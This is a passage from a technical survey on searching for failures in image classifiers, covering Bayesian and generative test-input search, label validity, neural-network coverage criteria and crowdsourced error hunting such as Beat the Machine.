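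Choosing inputs with a surrogate saves queries to the classifier, whereas the searches of a pool were designed to save labels. It helps most when producing or classifying an input takes a lot of time or computation, and it works best when the inputs are described by few parameters. A photograph has so many pixel values that almost every possible image is far from all those already queried, so the surrogate's predictions would be uncertain nearly everywhere.

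Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, deal with this by searching only a few numbers per image. Their tool, BayesWarp, finds the parts of the image that matter most to the prediction, lays a coarse grid over them and searches for an amount to add to the pixels in each cell. The grid has one cell for handwritten digits, four for CIFAR-10's small photographs and 16 for ImageNet photographs. At each step, the tool samples 32 possible changes and queries the one with the highest index. It targets one wrong class at a time, starting with the class that had the second-highest confidence, and moves to another when the budget for that class runs out.

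The paper describes a score whose weights adapt during the search. If t is the confidence in the target class and o the confidence in the original class, the score is

t/(t + o) × t − o/(t + o) × o = (t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o

so the weights cancel, leaving a plain difference between two confidences much like the one DeepHyperion uses.

Duan and colleagues tested BayesWarp on six networks, using 100 correctly classified training images for each network and 10,000 changes per image. The main version changed the prediction for all 100 images on each of the four photograph networks, and for 47% and 49% of images on the two digit networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, it produced 4,752 changed predictions, compared with 4,124 and 2,092 for two rival tools.

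BayesWarp is a white-box tool. It needs access to the network's internals because it uses gradients to find the important parts of the image. The researchers also tested a version without that step, which as described needs only the network's confidences. This version changed 47% to 60% as many predictions as the full tool, and its altered images looked less like the originals. Its results are closer to what someone limited to queries could expect, though the experiments did not compare it with other black-box methods.

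No one checked the true labels of the altered images. The researchers counted a failure whenever the prediction differed from the one for the original image, and they call this a violation of stability rather than of correctness. They used CLIP, a model that compares images and text, to measure how similar each altered image was to its original. About 71% of the failures had a similarity of at least 0.8, and 7% were below 0.6. High similarity doesn't guarantee that the true label is unchanged, since a single stroke can turn a 5 into a 6.

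The evidence that the Bayesian part helps is a comparison with a version of the tool that chose its changes at random. The random version recorded far fewer failures, but on all six networks its count is 5% of the full tool's, to the last decimal place printed (for example, 159.5 against 3,190.4 and 237.6 against 4,752.0). Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio so exactly, and the paper does not explain it. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is weak support for choosing Bayesian optimisation over random changes.

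### Searching combinations of attributes

DeepHyperion and BayesWarp both start from existing images. A text-to-image model can draw a scene that nobody has photographed, and Metzen and colleagues use one to search a list of attributes systematically:

1. List the attributes that matter in the intended use, and the values each can take. For minivans, they listed viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.
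2. Choose a smaller set of combinations in which every set of values for any three attributes appears at least once. This left 1,230.
3. Turn each combination into a prompt and generate 16 images from it with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model.
4. Query the classifier on every image and rank the combinations by the median confidence in a wrong class, such as "snowplow".

A smaller case shows how the second step works. Suppose a minivan can be white or orange, in a city or a forest, and seen from the front or the rear. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

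| Colour | Background | View |
|---|---|---|
| White | City | Front |
| White | Forest | Rear |
| Orange | City | Rear |
| Orange | Forest | Front |

The last row would reveal a failure on all orange minivans in forests, but no row would reveal one that occurs only when they are seen from the rear. Covering every triple of values, as Metzen and colleagues did, would catch this second failure but could miss one that requires four particular values. For the minivans, covering triples reduced the number of images from about 300,000 to about 20,000.

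The highest-ranked prompt for snowplows described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the images "snowplow", and a vision transformer mislabelled 30% of 1,000 images the same way. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture did not mislead the transformer. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often photographed in snow, and that the rear view hides the most distinctive difference, the plough at the front.

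The same method can search for failures that are rare but especially offensive. In a second experiment, the researchers generated pictures of people and searched for any that a classifier would label "ape". Pictures of most groups were labelled correctly, but one network gave that label to up to 25% of the images of some groups, such as old African men with long hair.

Metzen and colleagues also tested whether the search would find planted failures. They built classifiers to fail on one of 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background. With 16 images per combination, the search ranked the planted combination close to the top. As the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked far better than two later versions, apparently because it followed the prompts more faithfully. Picture quality mattered less, and even visibly rough images gave good rankings.

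### Letting failures suggest the description

A list of attributes can only reveal failures that involve something on the list. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) start without a list in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They generate many images from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly" and keep those that the classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these images, and each description becomes a new prompt. If the classifier gets images from the new prompt wrong more often than images from the plain one, the description may identify a failure region. Finally, they test each sentence of the description separately to see which one raises the error rate.

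They tried this on ResNet-50 for three ImageNet classes, choosing one wrong label for each. They generated images from each prompt until ResNet-50 had given 20 of them the chosen wrong label.

| Prompt | Wrong label | Share of images with that label | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.0032% | 625,000 |
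| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | Chain-link fence | 1.73% | 1,200 |

The mistake was about 14 times as common with a green background, 500 times as common on a flower and 3,700 times as common in a net. These ratios are large mainly because the plain prompts so rarely led to the chosen mistake. The rate of wrong labels of any kind for flies rose from 0.48% to 4.11%, roughly ninefold.

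The search also missed a description that caused more errors. When the researchers themselves tried a Persian cat walking in the snow, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background. Presumably, the plain prompt had produced few images of cats in snow, so few captions could have mentioned snow.

Metzen and colleagues measured how uneven the output of a plain prompt can be. They generated 40,000 images of "a car" and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, type and background. The rarest combinations accounted for fewer than 1 in 10,000 images. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination accounted for at least 1 in 200 images.

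The better method therefore depends on what the user already knows. A user who knows the conditions in which the classifier will work can list them and check them evenly with about 20,000 images. If the user has no idea what might go wrong, they can derive descriptions from the failures instead, but this may take millions of images.

### Where the true labels come from

An image generated from a text prompt takes its label from the prompt, so nobody has to label it. For example, an image generated from the prompt "minivan" counts as a minivan. The label is wrong if the generator draws something else. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts. When they asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one of the images contained a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

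Even if a generator rarely draws the wrong object, its mistakes can account for most of the failures that a search reports. Suppose it makes 10,000 images and draws the wrong object in 145 of them. The classifier errs on 1% of the other 9,855, or about 99 images. If the classifier correctly rejects the 145 bad images, the search reports about 244 failures, and about 60% of them are the generator's mistakes. This percentage rises as the classifier becomes more accurate.

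Metzen and colleagues take the median over 16 images, which protects against a few bad images in a group but not against a combination that the generator usually gets wrong. A search for failures will rank such a combination highly. They say there is no reliable way to detect this without an oracle, such as a person. As indirect evidence, they note that a newer network, ConvNeXt, labelled only 1% of the minivan images "snowplow", so most of them probably did show minivans. Failures shared by two classifiers are more ambiguous. When Wiles and colleagues collected images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, a second one trained from a different random start also got 78% of them wrong. The two networks may have the same weakness, but both would also be marked wrong on an image that doesn't show the requested object.

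Searches that edit an existing image usually assume that its label stays the same. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this assumption on five generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They generated 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers with each tool, all starting from a 5, and 20 photographs starting from pizza. The classifier's prediction had changed for every image. Two online workers then labelled each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and the researchers set aside images when the two disagreed about whether they belonged.

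An apparent failure is a real error only if people can recognise the image and still give it the original label. The table combines the two rates that Riccio and Tonella report.

| Generator | What it alters | Access needed | Genuine errors: digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | Internals | 74% | 60% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | Internals | 99% | 48% | 95% |
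| Sinvad | A generative model's coordinates | Internals or queries | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generative model's inner features | Queries | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | Queries | 93% | 5% | Not tested |

The results for house numbers are worrying for anyone who can only query the classifier, because the three tools that can work with queries alone did worst. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still a 5. A wider study might find different rates, since every image started from one digit or one kind of food, and the photograph results for each tool come from at most 20 images.

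Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which check whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. Their results matched people's judgments 78% of the time, but they check only whether an image belongs to the task, not which label it should have. They accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers. A searcher without the training data would also have to train the validators on something else, such as the pool.

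The remaining option is to have people label the generated images, but this uses the labelling budget that the generator was meant to save. They need to label fewer images if they check only apparent failures, or one image from each grid cell or prompt. They should not see the expected label, which might influence them, and they need a way to reject an image. Even then, the answers are not always clear. For 24% to 32% of each tool's images, the two workers disagreed about whether the image was a house number, probably because the pictures were small and blurred.

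Tests of newer models that answer questions about images face the same problem, and two papers use people to deal with it. *FuzzingRL* (2026) trains a generator to write questions about photographs that GPT-4o will answer wrongly. Human judges mark each answer as right or wrong and decide whether the question can be answered from the photograph. Reporting the share of unanswerable questions separately matters because the generator could otherwise raise its failure count by asking about things that are not in the picture. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) alters the image, the text or both in a task that involves locating something in a picture. People attempt the same task on the altered inputs, and their accuracy is compared with the model's. A model's mistake is much stronger evidence of a weakness if people still find the right place.

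### Whether the failures recur on real images

A generated image can have the right label and still contain artefacts that no camera would produce. Wiles and colleagues therefore tested their descriptions on photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 for each query. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee", and none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets "chain-link fence", and none of the ordinary crayfish. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to be conclusive. If the flowers and nets made no difference, both "bee" errors would still fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time, and all four "chain-link fence" errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

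Metzen and colleagues picked the 16 real photographs that best matched their snowplow prompt. The networks labelled between six and eight of them "snowplow", so the mistake also happens on real photographs. ConvNeXt made the mistake on six of the 16, but on only 1% of the generated images. They didn't report a comparable test on ordinary photographs of minivans, which would have shown how much of the effect was due to the colour, the snow and the viewpoint.

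Both studies suggest that failure rates on generated images are a poor guide to failure rates in use. On ImageNet's test photographs, the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues examined misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On images generated from the plain prompts, it misclassified less than 1% of each, probably because the generator tends to draw typical, clearly visible examples. The generator can also produce rare cases too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish images contained a blue one, whereas an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue.

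A failure found this way is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on real photographs. The number of photographs needed depends on how often the classifier fails on them. If it gets a quarter of them wrong, 11 photographs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it gets only 0.72% wrong, the rate at which generated images of flies on flowers were mistaken for bees, about 415 photographs are needed for the same chance.

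## Using test-coverage measures to guide or judge the search

When a search finds no failures, the classifier may be reliable, or the search may have kept trying the same few kinds of input. Software testers face the same doubt when a program passes all its tests. They partly address it by measuring how much of the program the tests ran, and researchers have tried to apply this idea to classifiers.

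### Coverage in ordinary software

A test can't reveal a fault in a line of code that it never runs. Testers therefore measure code coverage, which is the percentage of lines that the tests run, or of branches that they take at each "if". Low coverage shows that the testing was incomplete, but even full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a faulty line may go wrong only for certain values.

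Coverage can also guide a search for failures, in a method known as coverage-guided fuzzing:

1. Start with a few ordinary inputs and record what each one reaches in the program.
2. Pick one of them and alter it slightly.
3. Run the program on the altered input, and save the input as a failure if the program misbehaves.
4. If the altered input reached something that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection, even if nothing went wrong.
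5. Return to step 2 until coverage reaches a target or time runs out.

Suppose a program crashes only on the word "DOG" and checks the letters one at a time. Random three-letter inputs would crash it once in 17,576 tries on average. A fuzzer that changes one random letter at a time keeps the first input that starts with "D", because that input reaches the second check, and later keeps one that starts with "DO". It needs fewer than 500 tries on average to crash the program. Coverage helps here because each newly reached line is a step towards the crash.

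Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers that apply this loop or its parts to neural networks. The assumption is that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. This is less obviously true of a classifier than of the program above, because a new pattern of activity inside a network may not bring the search closer to a wrong label.

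Step 3 also needs a way to recognise a failure, because a wrong label, unlike a crash, looks like any other output. *DeepXplore*, the tool that introduced coverage for neural networks, ran several similarly trained networks on each altered image and kept the image if they labelled it differently. TensorFuzz looks for numerical errors and for differences between the outputs of a network and a lower-precision copy of it. Neither tool needs human labels, but comparing networks misses any error they all share.

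A coverage criterion is any measure of how much of a model or its input space the tests exercise. Pool coverage is different: it measures how much of the pool lies close to an error already found. Coverage criteria count correct predictions as well as wrong ones and need no true labels. A test set can therefore reach 100% on a coverage criterion without revealing any errors, and its pool coverage is then 0.

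### Neuron coverage

Code coverage itself is useless for a neural network, because the program performs the same arithmetic on every input. What varies is the output of the network's neurons, the small units that each combine several numbers into one. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed to count neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

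Take a layer of five neurons, with outputs scaled so that the weakest in the layer is 0 and the strongest is 1.

| Neuron | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first photograph covers A and E, the second adds B and the third adds D, so coverage rises from 40% to 60% to 80%. With a threshold of 0.75, the three photographs cover only A and D, so coverage is 40%. With a threshold of 0, they cover all five neurons.

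The threshold probably explains much of the disagreement about how hard full coverage is to reach. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, a few inputs ran all of the code but covered less than 34% of the neurons. With a threshold of 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Yet *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a test set with full neuron coverage is easy to find, and that a network can pass it and still be vulnerable to trivial adversarial examples.

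Neuron coverage requires the output of every neuron, so someone who can only query a classifier cannot compute it. The same is true of most of its successors, some of which also need the training data.

One of these successors removes the threshold. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, their score is the variance of its outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. Two inputs that give outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more inputs, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the test set still contains the first two.

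Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs at +5 and −5 come first, all four inputs are kept and the final score is 62.5, but if those two come last, the score is 100. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. They argue that a coverage criterion should never fall as tests are added, should not depend on their order and should have a known maximum, so that a tester can tell how much is left to cover.

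### Covering combinations of input features

A searcher without access to the network can measure coverage of the inputs instead. *TEASMA* (2023) describes one such measure, the input distribution coverage of Dola and colleagues. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each input into a short list of coordinates and can rebuild an approximate copy from them. Its training encourages each coordinate to control a separate feature, such as the slant of a digit. The measure then works as follows:

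1. Train the autoencoder on the classifier's training inputs.
2. Convert each test input into coordinates, leaving out inputs that do not resemble the training inputs.
3. Divide the range of each coordinate into intervals.
4. For every group of, say, three coordinates, count the combinations of intervals that the test inputs reach, and divide by the number possible.

Counting only small groups of coordinates keeps the task manageable, as in Metzen and colleagues' search of attributes. Ten coordinates with ten intervals each have ten billion full combinations, but only 4,500 combinations of two intervals and 120,000 of three. One input covers 45 of the pairs and 120 of the triples, so full coverage takes at least 100 inputs for pairs and 1,000 for triples. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) takes the rationale from ordinary software, where testing combinations of a few parameters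 can be a very effective way to find faults.

The measure requires training inputs, but not true labels or access to the classifier's internals. A searcher without training inputs would have to train the autoencoder on the pool. Leaving out unfamiliar inputs prevents a tester from raising coverage with meaningless images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) notes that the coverage-guided tools it reviewed did not check whether their generated inputs followed the training distribution, so some of the failures they reported could be invalid inputs.

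In their overview of earlier criteria, Kim and colleagues describe input distribution coverage as strongly correlated with fault detection. Such a correlation is most informative when the test sets are the same size, because larger sets tend to have both more coverage and more failures, even if coverage itself doesn't help find them.

### The diversity of a test set

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measure how different the test inputs are from one another, without dividing the input space into cells. They pass each image through VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and take 512 values from one of its later layers as the image's features. They then rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If V is a table with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of the set is

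G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and det is the determinant. G is the square of the volume of the box that the rows span. For two images, the "box" is a parallelogram. It is thin when the images have similar features and wide when they do not.

Suppose each image has only two features. One set contains the images (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3), and the other contains (1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Each entry of V × Vᵀ comes from multiplying two rows feature by feature and adding the results:

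| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| First image with itself | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Second image with itself | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First image with second | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| G | 1.04 × 0.90 − 0.96² = 0.014 | 1.04 × 0.82 − 0.28² = 0.774 |

The second set scores over 50 times as high. With hundreds of images, the determinant becomes too large for a computer to store, so the researchers use its logarithm.

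Adding an image to the set reduces G to 0 if the image is a copy of one already there, or if its features are all exactly half those of another. G is also 0 whenever there are more images than features, so larger sets need features from a layer with more values. The measure therefore does not meet the first requirement of Kim and colleagues, that coverage should never decrease as tests are added, and is useful only for comparing sets of the same size.

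Within that limit, geometric diversity seems to measure variety. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took sets of 100 images from a single class and replaced some of them with images from a second class, then a third, and so on up to ten classes. Geometric diversity rose with every added class. A simpler score, based on the standard deviation of each feature, rose less steadily. A third score, based on how well a set of images compresses, did not rise consistently and took about an hour per set to compute.

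Computing G requires no queries to the classifier, which is convenient, but it also means that the most diverse set is the same for every classifier. G therefore cannot be used to direct labels towards a particular classifier's weaknesses.

### Whether higher coverage means more failures

Early support for neuron coverage came from adversarial examples. *DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed a set of more detailed criteria, added such examples to existing test sets and found that coverage tended to rise. This is weak evidence because, under most of these criteria, adding inputs cannot lower coverage, whether or not the inputs reveal errors. Preliminary experiments in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) also suggested that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide up, while natural inputs are sparse. Searches that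 raised coverage had probably found failures because they were looking for adversarial examples rather than because coverage was high.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. They used these to test six classifiers and two networks that steer a car, and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three qualities:

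| Quality of the test set | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results are a good reason not to generate inputs by maximising neuron coverage, but they are weaker evidence against using coverage to judge existing test sets. The added term competes with the attack's goal, so strengthening it could lower the success rate even if coverage were harmless. Also, a "defect" here is a successful attack on an altered image, which may have little to do with the errors a classifier makes on ordinary photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, and they stress that they found a lack of correlation rather than a causal effect.

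*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examines a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, who found that generating inputs to raise coverage uncovered fewer defects than following the network's gradients. Both methods require access to the network's internals, so neither is available to someone who can only query it, but the result shows that coverage was a poor use of that access even for people who had it.

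### Counting distinct faults in ordinary images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether coverage or diversity predicts errors on unaltered images rather than adversarial examples. They used six networks trained on digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs. For each network they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

The researchers counted distinct faults instead of errors, so that near-copies of one error would not add to the total. To estimate the number of faults, they described each misclassified image by its VGG-16 features, true class and predicted class, then grouped similar images with a clustering program. They counted each group as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network, and discarded the errors that the program left ungrouped.

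They checked the groups by retraining two of the networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Errors within a group therefore seem to share a cause, though the test covered only the ten largest groups for each network.

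The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the number of faults in a set. This correlation is 1 if the two rank the sets in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table shows how many of the 30 combinations of network and set size gave a positive, statistically significant correlation.

| Measure | What it measures | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
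| Geometric diversity | Volume spanned by the image features | 30 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of each image feature | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's output range reached | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are ever among the strongest in their layer | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | How improbable the internal values are, given the training data | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose output exceeds a threshold | 2 |
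| Boundary coverage | Neurons with outputs outside the expected range | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons with outputs above the expected range | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Distance of the internal values from those of the training data | 0 |

The seven coverage criteria had 18 significant results out of 210. Chance would produce about five if coverage and faults were unrelated, so there may be a faint relationship, but it is far too weak to guide a search. Coverage was also only weakly related to diversity, with 13 significant positive correlations out of 175.

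The advantage of geometric diversity is fairly consistent but small. On four of the six networks, its correlations with the number of faults were between 0.25 and 0.39. At a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse of two randomly chosen test sets contains more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results are surprisingly consistent. If the true correlation is about 0.3, a test with 60 sets should be significant about two times in three, so we would expect about 20 significant results, but there were 30. The 20 correlations for those four networks also have a standard deviation of only 0.04, whereas chance alone should produce about 0.12. The exact figures deserve some caution until another team repeats the experiment.

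Diversity's advantage appears only when similar errors count as one fault. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain number of errors. The researchers judged similarity mainly by the same VGG-16 features that they used to measure diversity, so a diverse set might include more groups of similar errors simply because it is spread out in those features. To test this, they grouped all the test images for two of the networks, including the images classified correctly. Sets that included more of these general groups did not contain more faults. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the measures of diversity and faults still rely largely on the same features.

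This study differs from a practical search in two further ways. The networks classified only 83% to 88% of their test images correctly, so even a random set contained many errors. The researchers also compared random sets without trying to build a diverse one. A search that maximised diversity might favour unusual images that the classifier classifies correctly, as happened when Lakkaraju and colleagues picked the images furthest from the training data.

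Researchers are still debating criteria that use internal values. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. In 2026, Duan and colleagues argued that maximising coverage rewards activity that is irrelevant to the classifier's decision as much as activity that determines it. Their tool BayesWarp does not aim for coverage, yet they report that it reached high coverage of the neurons that matter most to the decision, which suggests that coverage can be a by-product of a good search.

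### Coverage as a record of what nobody has tested

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that testers still use code coverage widely, although its correlation with defects is also in doubt. One defence of the practice is that coverage shows what is still untested, which is useful to know even if coverage doesn't predict the number of failures.

This is a weak defence of neuron coverage. If neuron C in the example never becomes active, the tester doesn't know what sort of photograph would activate it, or whether any valid photograph could. By contrast, a programmer can read an unused line of code and often work out which input would run it.

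The defence works better for features that people can recognise. If a grid of coat colour and snout length has an empty cell for white animals with long snouts, the searcher knows which pictures to look for next. With an autoencoder, whose coordinates are harder to interpret, the searcher can generate an image from an untested combination of coordinates to see roughly what such inputs look like.

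A filled cell in a feature grid is limited evidence that the classifier handles that cell correctly. Code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs which run the same code will either all fail or all succeed, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain, but inputs in the same cell need not behave alike. If the classifier errs on 30% of the inputs in a cell, a single random check has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong. It is therefore more useful to report the number of labels in each cell than the percentage of cells filled.

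A grid, like a list of attributes, doesn't measure coverage of features it omits. Suppose a searcher labels 80 pictures that fill every combination of colour and snout length, but the classifier fails on animals wearing a harness, which appear in 1% of pictures regardless of colour or snout length. The chance that none of the 80 pictures shows a harness is 45%, and coverage of the grid will be full even then. Dividing colour into finer shades would make the search look more thorough but no more likely to find the failure.

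With an autoencoder, the searcher doesn't have to list the features, but the autoencoder learns them from its own training images. If those are the photographs of black dogs and pale cats that trained the classifier, it may classify white dogs as unfamiliar and leave them out of the count. Coverage could then be complete even though no test included the animals that the classifier confidently mislabels. Training the autoencoder on the pool avoids this if the pool contains enough white dogs. With either kind of grid, the searcher can also choose pictures at random within each cell, rather than typical examples, so that features nobody recorded may vary too.

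## Paying people to find failures

A person can think of trying a dog in a harness even if nobody recorded harnesses as a feature and no picture in the pool shows one. Attenberg and colleagues paid people for such ideas through a system called Beat the Machine, in which workers submitted the addresses of web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. The researchers tried it on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, both meant to help advertisers keep their ads off such pages. They also described the versions of the task that failed, which are a good guide to designing one.

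### Four designs for one task

In the first version, the searchers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Separate judges decided what each page contained, so nobody ruled on a page that could earn them a bonus. The judges were freelancers whom the researchers had trained or, in the experiments, student interns.

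This version worked poorly because the verdict took between a few minutes and a few hours to arrive. Workers didn't know whether they were doing well, so they had little chance to learn which pages the classifier got wrong.

In the second version, the worker saw the classifier's label as soon as they entered an address. If they thought the label was wrong, they could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once the judges agreed. This fixed the delay, but hate speech is so rare that most errors are false alarms, and submitting those was the easiest way to earn a bonus. Workers submitted few of the hateful pages labelled "harmless" that the researchers wanted. Some workers cheated by entering random addresses and always claiming the classifier was wrong.

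The third version split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier labels harmless and one for harmless pages that it labels offensive. This is the same decision as choosing a critical class. The split also made cheating harder, because the system could immediately reject any page that didn't fit the task. In the task for missed hate speech, for example, a page that the classifier clearly labelled as hateful earned nothing, whatever the worker claimed.

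The fourth version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error made with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less, and one made when the classifier was unsure earned little. Workers also got a small bonus if the classifier was right but unsure, for instance if it gave a hateful page only a 60% chance of being hateful.

A bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence is a fairly weak incentive to look for confident errors. If the bonus was 50 cents times the confidence, an error at 0.99 paid 49.5 cents, 1.5 times the 33 cents for an error at 0.66. But a calibrated classifier is wrong 34 times as often at 0.66 as at 0.99. If workers found errors at those rates, they would earn much more from the low-confidence errors. A requester who wants only confident errors could make the bonus rise more steeply with confidence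 or pay no bonus below a confidence threshold.

### What the workers found

The researchers compared the final version with checking pages sampled evenly across the range of the classifier's scores. This stratified sample includes more doubtful predictions than a plain random sample, so it usually contains more errors. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of the sample and 27% of the workers' submissions. For adult content, it was wrong on 16% of the sample and over 25% of the submissions.

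The errors that workers found were also more serious. A quarter of them were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were near misses. A calibrated classifier would make no errors at that confidence.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because workers saw the prediction before deciding whether to submit a page. Suppose a worker looks up 100 pages and the classifier is wrong on five. If the worker submits those five and 13 others, the error rate is 28% of submissions but only 5% of the pages looked up. The stratified sample had no such filter. The comparison also leaves out the time workers spent searching.

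73% of the hate-speech submissions were not errors, even though workers could see the predictions. Some workers may have been collecting the small bonus for doubtful but correct predictions. Others may have disagreed with the judges about what counts as hate speech, or submitted pages carelessly.

### What each error cost

At an error rate of 27%, workers submitted an average of 3.7 pages for each confirmed hate-speech error. Base pay for 3.7 pages was about 0.7 cents, so with the largest bonus an error cost at most about 51 cents, not counting the judges' pay or any small bonuses for doubtful predictions.

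*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the judges' pay. A student intern who cost $15 an hour could classify 200 websites an hour, or 7.5 cents per site. With Beat the Machine, judging 3.7 pages would add about 28 cents per error, bringing the total to 79 cents. Finding an error in the stratified sample would take about 11 judgements, or 83 cents. On these figures the two methods cost about the same per error, but more of the errors found by Beat the Machine are confident ones. Beat the Machine would be cheaper if hateful pages take longer to judge than the adult websites behind the 7.5-cent figure. A plain random search needs 20,000 pages to find one missed hateful page, and paying interns to judge them would cost $1,500.

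The low cost also depends on what pay the workers would accept. To earn $15 an hour from 50-cent bonuses, a worker would have to find a confirmed error every two minutes.

### Whether the errors formed patterns

Attenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the workers had found isolated errors or whole areas that the classifier got wrong. Using only the workers' finds, they trained a new model to tell offensive pages the classifier had missed from harmless pages it had flagged, and tested it on finds they had held back. It did fairly well, though it would have had nothing to learn if every error were isolated. A model trained and tested on the stratified sample did worse. Each model did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of error.

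This result may overstate how much the model learned. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a hole in the classifier, they kept returning to it, for instance with pornography in several languages. If the finds include many similar pages, some will end up in the training set and others in the test set, and the model will score well even if it has learned to catch only a few kinds of page. Holding back all the finds of certain workers, or all pages from certain websites, for testing would have been stricter.

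The researchers could not easily use these errors to repair the classifier. According to Ipeirotis, adding them to its training data made its overall performance worse. The errors could still be used to identify pages on which the classifier should not be trusted.

A longer journal version followed in 2015. In an interview about it with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described using the idea on a system that detects misconduct in financial institutions. Its data already contained past cases, so independent financial analysts came up with cases that nobody had caught yet or might anticipate. Analysts know far more about the subject than most online workers, but an invented case has no web page that a judge can look up, so a second analyst would have to confirm that the case is realistic and is misconduct.

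### Choosing errors from a fixed collection

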